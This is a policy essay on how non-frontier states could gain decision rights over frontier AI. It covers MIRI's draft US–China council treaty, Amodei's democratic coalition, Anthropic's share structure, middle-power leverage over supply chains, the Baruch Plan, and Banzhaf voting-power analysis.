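Computing power is the main obstacle. In October 2025 the United States had about fourteen times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined. Abecassis and colleagues argue that good research choices can partly make up for this gap, and point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the leading models while spending less. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. A coalition with the budget of the proposed European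 laboratory could pay for both. That budget would fall far short if a single run instead cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which is MacAskill's figure.

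## The case for leaving decisions to the leading states

A coalition without a frontier state can vote only on its own models, and some writers think non-frontier states should have little or no vote on the leading states' models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. It would put a council of the United States and China in charge. Dario Amodei would rely on democratic governments to regulate the companies on their own territory. Bostrom's open investment model would leave decisions to the company and its home government, and let everyone else buy shares.

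### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold and a level that some near-frontier models of 2025 had already passed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. The parties would also track AI chips and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

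Article III sets up an Executive Council and a technical body led by a Director-General. The Council's only members at first are the United States and China. It appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them. The table combines Article III with the rules on training in Article IV.

| Decision | Who takes it | If Washington and Beijing disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Overall policy and the budget | The Council, by consensus | Nothing changes |
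| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | The Council | Apparently no inspection |
| Changing a threshold or technical definition | The technical body proposes, and either Council member can veto | The old rule stays |
| Urgent change to a threshold or to the research limits | The Director-General alone, for thirty days | The change lapses |
| Starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who must both approve | No run |
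| Pausing a run that shows worrying capabilities | The technical body | Either Council member can veto the pause |

The last row shows a weakness. China could block an American run from starting, but once the run had started, the United States could apparently veto an order to pause it.

Every other party would accept the same limits but have no vote. The agreement would give them a forum for consultation, and the Council could invite selected parties to its discussions, where they could speak and see some of the sensitive information. Neither arrangement would give them decision rights. They would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which only Council members fund. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would probably not even be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does under the NPT.

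Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may grow to include states with significant power or some specific leverage over AI development, and they leave the choice to negotiation. Article III has no criteria or procedure for admitting them. Because the Council acts by consensus, either founder could presumably keep a newcomer out. A new member could single-handedly block policy and veto the technical body, so a Council seat is worth far more than one of the 35 on the IAEA board, and the two founders have a reason to admit very few states. A new member still could not approve or refuse training runs, because Article IV gives that power specifically to American and Chinese inspectors.

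Scher and colleagues describe the Council as emulating the "NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's. But a body of two members with a veto each is much more like the American–Soviet arms treaties they also cite, under which each side checked the other.

They argue that a small Council could adapt the agreement more easily because fewer parties would have to consent to a change. This could matter a lot because, by an estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. In a little over four years it would take 10²², and a developer could train it without telling anyone. The treaty's research ban is meant to stop this trend, but if some research continued despite the ban, the thresholds would have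 to come down quickly. Judging by the IAEA amendment that has been waiting to take effect since 1999, a treaty that needed the consent of two thirds of its members could not lower them in time.

This is a good reason not to give Kenya or France a veto over lowering a threshold, but a much weaker reason to deny them a vote on raising one. A treaty could let the Council tighten the limits alone and require a majority of all parties to loosen them, without slowing emergency changes. Having only two members doesn't guarantee speed either. If the Director-General lowered a threshold overnight, it would go back up after thirty days unless both governments agreed to keep it down.

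An excluded state's main protection is that the ban also binds the two leading states. Neither could start a large permitted run without the other's inspectors, and if they quarrelled, the existing limits would stay in force. Their rivalry therefore protects other states from either leader acting alone, but not from both acting together. The two could agree to raise the thresholds. They also appoint the Director-General, and the technical body can exempt projects that the Director-General considers safe, including runs above 10²⁴ operations.

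Other states would be more exposed. An Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show the technical body its code and data and then get permission from both Washington and Beijing. A country that stayed outside the treaty would face export controls on chips. If it seemed to be working towards superintelligence, it would also face sanctions and possibly sabotage.

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that this is illegitimate by arguing that decision-making power should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", because no agreement can work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore needs nearly every state to comply, and they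 expect states to do so once the danger is understood, with security and access to computing power as further inducements. They also point out that without a treaty, control over superintelligence might end up with one to ten people at a private company, who would be less accountable than a two-country council.

Governments that think extinction is a real possibility may find this convincing. Others would notice that existing models stay in use and the leading states own the best ones, so the freeze would also keep most countries behind. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping applies to this treaty more than to almost any other proposal.

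IFP, an American think tank, proposed a milder division of labour in 2026. The United States would use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth. Other countries would supply expertise and help develop verification through their national AI institutes, but they would not help write the guidelines.

The American government has been more willing to deal with China than with international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by such bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

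### A coalition of democracies

Amodei would talk to China about safety but would not give it half the control. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. He therefore wants democracies to stay ahead and form a coalition whose members share chips and chip-making machines and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. A policy paper Anthropic published the same year adds that democracies can shape the rules and norms for AI if they lead.

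Allies would have very little formal say in decisions about American models. The essay describes coordination among sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". It proposes no voting rule, board or procedure for settling disputes. Members would adopt compatible safety standards, and their regulators would learn from one another.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and he uses the US Federal Aviation Administration as his example. But he writes mainly about American law, and his scheme would give the power over American developers to the US government. If British officials objected that the American tests were too weak, the US government could still approve the model.

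Aviation regulators accept this arrangement without much difficulty. In March 2019, after two crashes, China and the European Union grounded Boeing's 737 MAX before the FAA did. They didn't need a say in US decisions, because they could prevent crashes on their own territory by keeping the plane out of their airspace. A national ban on an AI model protects a country much less, since attackers can still use the model from abroad.

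*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out three steps for slowing AI development. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, "the US and other democratic governments" would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

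Nearly all the companies in the second step are American, so in practice it would be mostly an American agreement. In his November summary of the plan, Amodei described democratic governments working with industry to govern the pace. That could give allies a larger part, though he again described no way for them to outvote Washington. The summary also mentions only the United States coordinating with China, whereas the earlier version included other democracies in that step, though this may just be shorthand. Neither version guarantees countries such as Japan or Canada a place in the talks.

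Coalition members would get chips, economic benefits and a promise of mutual defence. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met the coalition's standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. But he doesn't explain who would write those standards or judge whether an applicant had met them.

A member's access to models would also depend on the American government. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Mythos and Fable entirely for several weeks to comply with the June restrictions. A coalition agreement could limit the government's power over members' access, but Amodei's essay proposes no such limit.

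He answers the charge of illegitimacy by arguing that somebody will lead in AI, and that a group of elected governments is a better leader than an autocracy. He thinks powerful AI cannot safely be left entirely to governments, even elected ones, or to companies, and wants each to check the other. He could also argue that states would join the coalition voluntarily and keep their sovereignty. This is a strong answer to Beijing, but a weaker one to Kenya or Brazil, whose citizens elect their own governments but have no vote in the United States, or to Ryan's objection that a designed pathogen would not stop at the coalition's borders.

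A different objection is that democracies cannot gain enough time by themselves. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause and then negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and gives the MIRI draft as one possible model.

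Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. But if the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, the United States could not take even one extra year without China catching up.

Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't change this. Suppose the United States halved its rate of progress while China carried on as before. The lead would last twelve months instead of six, but American developers would make six months' worth of progress in that time, so they would still gain only six months. Stricter chip controls could lengthen the lead, but Washington needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers for those controls. Amodei's coalition would ask for that cooperation without offering these countries a vote.

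### Shares instead of votes

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, foreign states' influence would depend on the terms on which companies sell shares. Anthropic published its terms in October 2026.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a planned Nasdaq listing, describes five classes of shares. The table adds a few details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

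| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A holding company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
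| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

A foreign government that bought 20% of the Class A shares would have about 10% of the votes on ordinary matters, at least five times what a 20% owner had in Bostrom's example with founders' shares. Those votes would normally not change the outcome, because the founders' single share outvotes everybody else combined. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The government also could not help choose most of the directors, because the trust chooses them. The founders' position resembles that of the United States with 52% in MacAskill's plan, except that there is no equivalent of his list of major decisions.

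According to Lichtenberg, the public's votes would matter in two situations. If most of the founders could not agree on how to vote their special share, its votes would be split in the same way as the public's Class A votes, which would then settle the question. The founders also lose that share once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Public shareholders would then have much more influence, but the trust would still choose most of the board, and its power does not expire.

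A place on the trust would therefore give a foreign government more influence than any number of shares. The trust has five seats, four of them filled in October. The chair heads a global health organisation. The other three trustees are a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, a think-tank head who once advised Senator John McCain, and a physicist who advises the American government on national security. Anthropic wants the trustees to be independent experts, so a delegate taking instructions from the French or Kenyan government would not fit. Even the trust may not have the final say, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

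Anthropic is only one company, but its structure is not unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders who want to keep control can evidently find buyers for their shares, so foreign investors are unlikely to get real votes unless a law requires it or the company's owners insist on it.

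Under this model, foreign shareholders would still have a claim on the profits, backed by American property law. If AGI makes its developer extremely rich, a foreign pension fund that owns 1% of the company would get 1% of whatever it paid out to shareholders. Many countries might value that much more than a treaty seat with no money attached. But the shares would not protect the fund's home country from a dangerous release or an order from Washington to cut off the country's access.

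Anthropic's legal form gives outsiders a little more. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects, wherever they live. Only shareholders can sue over this duty under Delaware law, but in a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough to sue. Barbados could afford that but would probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved.

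Defenders of open investment respond to the complaint about windfalls for founders and early investors by arguing that those people invested under rules that everyone knew, that confiscating their gains afterwards would be unfair, and that governments can tax extremely large gains at higher rates. They also argue that open investment has a check that a government project lacks, because both the company and its host government have to approve before anything goes ahead. For a non-frontier state, though, the company and the host government would probably both be American, and most of the tax would probably go to the US Treasury.

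## Whether leading states would concede votes, and what could press them to

Whatever the voting rule, other states can vote on American or Chinese models only if the United States or China consents. Sceptics think no state gives up control of a technology that it expects to decide wars and economic rivalries. Others reply that the leaders cannot build frontier AI without things that only other states can supply. Forethought takes this view in a newsletter post about middle powers, meaning non-frontier states with enough wealth or industry to matter in a coalition. Forethought warns that the United States might come to produce, say, 99% of world output, and advises middle powers to bargain with Washington, which needs them to beat China.

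America's record fits both views. The United States gave up its control of Intelsat once it had most of what it wanted, and it never joined the International Seabed Authority. But neither satellites nor seabed minerals threatened any country's survival, as the atomic bomb did. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it offered to give it up.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American offer to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would inspect and license the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how.

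Baruch wanted an exception to the Security Council veto for atomic violations, so that no permanent member could block punishment for offenses such as making a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The United States would have lost its veto over such punishments too. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the commission in the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

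Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up controls. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Gromyko argued that the Security Council depended on agreement among the great powers and that Baruch's exception contradicted the Charter. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to want the veto. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, most members of the General Assembly, where the majority ruled, were closer to the United States.

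The commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, recorded that only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour. Their votes could only send the report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The plan failed within months, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

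Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but he objected to majority votes on punishment, which might lead to the use of force against his own country. A leading state today might similarly accept majority votes on technical standards but reject them on whether to shut down its best model.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough. One was that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable, so Washington could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its research progress and its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding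 whether to go on playing.

Inspection was another obstacle, because any inspection strict enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and the papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister were not convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

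The veto probably mattered less than the dispute over it. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically worthless because, if the system had broken down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, which a state can make without a vote.

American officials were also in no hurry. They had sent most of their troops home and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Many expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Baruch came to believe that the United States could insist on its terms, remarking, "After all, we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

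The episode supports the sceptics, though less than it might seem. A government with a monopoly formally proposed to give it up, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical plans can win wide support when a technology seems dangerous enough, even if that support is fragile and sometimes cynical. They also warn against reading too much into a single case. In AI, the leader has a rival only months behind, so Washington has less reason to be as complacent as Groves was.

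The United States also needs much more from other countries today than it did in 1946, when it needed little apart from uranium and was secretly trying to monopolise the best deposits.

### What other states could withhold

The table lists the main sources of pressure on the United States. The times are rough estimates.

| Source | Who holds it | How soon it would hurt | How Washington could respond |
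|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | The Netherlands, Japan | Months if they stop repairs, years if they only stop new sales | Withhold American parts and technology |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Weeks to months | Tariffs, weaker military protection |
| Sites and energy | Data-centre hosts such as the United Arab Emirates | Days for work done there | Move the work, refuse export licences for chips |
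| Researchers | The researchers themselves | Years | Higher pay from American companies |
| Market access | The EU and other large markets | Months under existing law, years for a new law | Tariffs, loss of access to models |

The Netherlands has the best-known leverage, because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But chips and machines already in use would keep working, so an embargo would mainly slow growth. It would also hurt Taiwanese and South Korean factories before it hurt a developer in California. South Korea could apply pressure faster by withholding the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

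Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects the United States to react even to a carefully framed middle-power project. Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, press its security partners, or impose national-security tariffs on chips and chip-making equipment. Its export rules already cover some machines that foreign companies make with American technology. ASML is particularly exposed because it makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego. Taiwan and South Korea could do the most damage quickly, but they depend most on American military support, so they are unlikely to try.

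But the United States could not easily replace these suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues, who propose a joint developer, estimate that bringing chip-making back to America would cost more than $500 billion over twenty years. A firm from a leading state can sometimes buy a promising foreign company before it becomes indispensable, as Google did with London's DeepMind in 2014. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees possible leverage for Britain in young companies that build AI infrastructure, such as Fractile and OLIX, but Britain would have to keep them.

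Non-frontier states have much less to withhold from China. ASML has never sold it the most advanced machines, so a threat to stop would be empty, although Beijing might greatly value an offer to start. China's developers are still only months behind despite years without those machines, which suggests that an embargo may achieve little.

Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at Carnegie, by contrast, think that finding leverage at bottlenecks in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a supplier can ask for better terms in a long contract without threatening an embargo, and Washington will know the consequences of a breakdown.

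A country's energy supply gives it the most bargaining power before a data centre is built. The UAE used its money, energy and location to win a large American data centre in Abu Dhabi and access to advanced models. Once the centre is running, the government could cut off its electricity in a day, but it would lose its investment and probably its supply of American chips. The developer could move much of the work elsewhere, since the United States controls roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power.

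Governments have even less control over researchers, because they cannot order them home from American companies. According to Abecassis and colleagues, Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of computing power, partly because it had too few leading researchers. So a mass departure would hurt an American developer, but this source of pressure will weaken as AI systems do more of the research.

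The EU can apply pressure through its market without controlling any part of the supply chain. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the EU market. The power to fine took effect in August 2026. The EU would probably need a new law to demand more, such as a European vote on releases as a condition of sale, and the AI Act took more than three years to pass. Public purchasing, on which EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, might be quicker. Authorities could favour developers that accept outside oversight, although trade rules limit how far they can discriminate against foreign suppliers.

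Brookings acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But closing the market would also deprive European hospitals and companies of the best models, and the June cut-off of Mythos showed that Washington is prepared to withhold them itself. Washington has also objected to milder rules. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that the US Embassy warned Britain that a ban affecting technology companies would burden American firms. President Trump had already issued an executive order against what the order called "overseas extortion" of such firms.

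### Bargaining as a coalition

Suppliers and large markets would have more power if they acted together. For example, the Dutch government could more confidently demand a vote if Japan and South Korea made the same demand and the EU promised to share the costs of retaliation.

The obvious US response is to organise the suppliers first. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed the EU joining. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

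The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had signed up to both. But the draft did not mention China, and its wording could cover a coalition of American allies that wanted votes over American models. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the draft.

The rivalry between the two leading states gives middle powers some leverage, since each leader wants to keep them from siding with the other. It also gives each leader a reason to offer them separate deals. If Japan could get guaranteed access to American models by leaving a coalition, the remaining members would have less to bargain with and more reason to ask for the same deal.

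Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, wanted to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security but insisted that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and says Britain should help them do so. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommended that Britain use its G20 presidency to promote global guardrails, while accepting that it needs the support of the United States and China.

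### Starting without the leaders

A more confrontational plan is a draft international agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Middle powers would act first and bring in the leading states later. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and imports of AI services from non-members. They would agree in advance on red lines for dangerous research and on a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

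The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, so no state would have to confront a superpower almost alone. The drafters hope that growing membership would make it steadily harder to stay out. Eventually the United States or China might join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow.

The two thresholds require different members. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have over a quarter of world GDP but only about 9% of the population. The EU and India alone would pass both tests, with about 22% of GDP and 23% of the population. They would have ASML's chipmaking machines but lack Taiwan's chip factories and South Korea's memory chips, so the agreement could start before its members had enough power over computing. MIRI, whose draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge, argues that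 a ban on superintelligence can work without universal membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Control of these seems a better test of a coalition's strength than GDP or population.

Members would share the burden of retaliation, but a superpower could still get them to leave one at a time, for example by offering India chips and military technology. Supporters accept that the first version did not address this problem, and suggest heavy penalties for members that defect. They also think the agreement would hold only if governments were deeply convinced of the danger.

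A superpower that expected to have superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous losses for the chance of dominating everyone else. The drafters concede that even complete economic isolation might then fail, which would leave only the threat of force. Few governments seem likely to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons.

The plan also aims mainly to impose a ban, and would not in itself give members votes on American or Chinese projects. It needs a separate verification system and could borrow one from the MIRI treaty, which sets out its inspection rules and its two-member council in different articles. A coalition strong enough to impose inspections could presumably insist on a share in running them.

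### Building a rival developer

Abecassis and colleagues favor a joint developer in which middle powers could pool computing power, researchers and data. They think even a model somewhat behind the best would give the participating states more weight in negotiations and make it harder for the United States or China to set rules alone.

Member governments would oversee the project, while an appointed leadership ran it with considerable freedom. The work would take place at a few central sites. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and might get access in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or publish them. Other countries could take part as research partners. Abecassis and colleagues want decisions made quickly, without a lengthy search for consensus, but they propose no voting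 rule, so it is unclear whether a small founder could stop a release.

Brookings's plan for shared industrial AI, such as robotics and systems for power grids, is more specific about voting. Major allocations would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or stall the project. Professionals would make the technical decisions. Countries would receive rights to shared computing facilities and intellectual property in return for their contributions.

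The joint developer would not need Washington's approval for its charter, but it would need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that computing power in practice means American processors, and their plan assumes continued access. The United States could therefore block the project by refusing export licences, and it might have more reason to do so as the project neared the frontier. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, has the same weakness, because its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia.

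The project's timetable has also slipped. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected Europe to have five large computing centres, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Commission did not open the tender for up to seven centres until July 2026, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until roughly mid-2028. The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, whereas five American companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. The blueprint may also underestimate the cost of keeping up. It projected that a leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, but noted that Amodei had expected $5–10 billion by then.

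### Whether middle powers want votes

Many of the sceptics writing in 2026 doubt that middle powers can shape frontier development at all. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates to shift their focus from global governance to national interests.

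Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the answer depends on how fast AI advances and how large the gap is between the best models and cheap alternatives, and they distinguish four futures on that basis. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have both the means and the motive to restrict its best models. Leverage over the supply chain is then worth the most, but they recommend using it to keep access to those models. Brookings also sets a modest aim of keeping enough choice and bargaining power that dependence does not become subordination.

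These goals compete with decision rights, because a supplier can use its leverage only once. If the Dutch government could get only one concession in return for ASML's machines, it might well choose guaranteed access to the best models over a vote on whether a California company may train the next one.

But a guarantee works only if Washington is willing to honour it. Suppliers might therefore ask for a narrower decision right, under which the United States could not cut off a partner's access without the consent of, say, two thirds of the partners. Washington could concede this more easily than a vote on training runs, since it could still build whatever it liked. But it would be giving up an emergency power that it used in June 2026, and it would probably insist on a national security exception.

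## Whether a formal vote gives real influence

A supplier choosing between guaranteed access to a model and a vote on its training will want to know how much the vote could change, and its share of the votes is a poor guide to that. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, and most weighted decisions needed 12. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each. Luxembourg's vote could change the result of these decisions only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls this probably the most famous case of a member with votes but no power.

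### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member could change the result. To calculate it, list every coalition with enough votes to pass a motion. A member is critical to a coalition if the motion would fail without it. The index for member *i* is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

where ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which *i* is critical, and the denominator adds up that number for all *n* members.

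MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project, which Forethought published, would give the United States 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15%, states in good standing 10%, and buyers 23%. Suppose each of these four blocs votes as one and a major decision needs two thirds of the votes. Six coalitions can then pass it:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| United States, founders | 67 | United States, founders |
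| United States, buyers | 75 | United States, buyers |
| United States, founders, states in good standing | 77 | United States, founders |
| United States, states in good standing, buyers | 85 | United States, buyers |
| United States, founders, buyers | 90 | United States |
| All four | 100 | United States |

The United States is critical six times, the founders twice, the buyers twice, and the states in good standing never. Dividing by the total of ten gives them power shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%. The states in good standing have 10% of the votes, but every coalition that passes a motion with them would also pass it without them. The buyers have the same power as the founders, despite having 50% more votes.

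A different threshold would change these results without anyone gaining or losing a vote:

| Votes needed | United States | Other founders | States in good standing | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two thirds | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 70% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |

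A higher threshold steadily reduces the American share of power, but it doesn't steadily help the smallest bloc. The states in good standing would have some power at 60%, none at two thirds, some again at 70% and none at 90%. A government negotiating such a treaty should therefore work out which coalitions could reach a threshold before agreeing to it.

The calculation assumes that countries buy all the shares on sale, that the reserved 10% carries votes, and that there is no separate requirement for six of the nine founders to agree. If that requirement applied and the eight smaller founders still voted together, that bloc and the United States would each have 50% of the power, and the buyers would have none because the nine founders together have 67% of the votes.

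The zero for the states in good standing also depends on the founders voting as a bloc. If the eight smaller founders instead held 1.875% each and voted separately, with no founders' requirement, the United States and the states in good standing would need only three of the eight to pass a motion. The states in good standing would then have about 15% of the power, the buyers 21%, the United States 52%, and the eight founders 12% between them. However, more than 180 states seem much less likely to vote as one than eight American allies do.

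### Voting power at the IMF

Researchers have applied the index to the IMF for decades, because its largest member has far more votes than any other. Petróczy calculated it for all 191 members on the Board of Governors. The table shows some of the results for decisions that need 85% of the votes and for ordinary decisions.

| Member | Share of votes | Power at 85% | Power at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
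| United States | 16.49% | 2.90% | 23.26% |
| China | 6.08% | 2.90% | 5.49% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 2.90% | 4.84% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.73% | 2.43% |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.58% | 2.05% |
| Kenya | 0.14% | 0.22% | 0.13% |
| Barbados | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

On ordinary decisions, the United States' share of power is about 1.4 times its share of the votes, while the other large members' shares of power are slightly smaller than their shares of the votes. The two shares match best when a decision needs 58% or 59% of the votes to pass. At 58%, the American share of power would be 16.93%, almost the same as its share of the votes.

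In the 85% figures, Germany is critical almost as often as the United States, even though only the United States has a veto over those decisions. This is because the index counts all coalitions equally, as if every member tossed a coin to decide how to vote. Coalitions formed like that seldom reach 85%, and those that do usually only just reach it, so losing any large member would drop them below the threshold.

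Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, distinguishes two kinds of power, following the sociologist James Coleman. The power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that a member could defeat by leaving. The power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that it could turn into winning ones by joining. Based on the votes each member held in 1999, both figures for the United States were 76% under simple majority. When a decision required 85% of the votes, its power to prevent action rose to 100%, but its power to initiate action fell to about one in 80,000.

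In the negotiations that created the IMF, the Americans wanted major decisions to need 80% of the votes, which would give them a veto because they were expected to have about a third. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, warned them in 1943 that the rule would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them. They insisted on it anyway. In 1969 the IMF raised the threshold to 85% so that the United States could keep its veto while paying a smaller share.

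In 1999 the United States had 17.55% of the votes. Leech also calculated that, to have 17.55% of the power, it would have needed 14% of the votes under simple majority and 70% under the 85% rule.

A state can lose voting share and still gain power. Petróczy cites a study by Dreyer and Schotter (1980) of a change to the IMF's charter that cut the voting shares of 38 countries but increased their power on the Banzhaf index. More often, voting share and power rise or fall together. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) found in *Influence in Weighted Committees* that the IMF's 2016 reform, which gave emerging economies more votes, increased their power over the choice of the IMF's head under all three election rules the paper tested.

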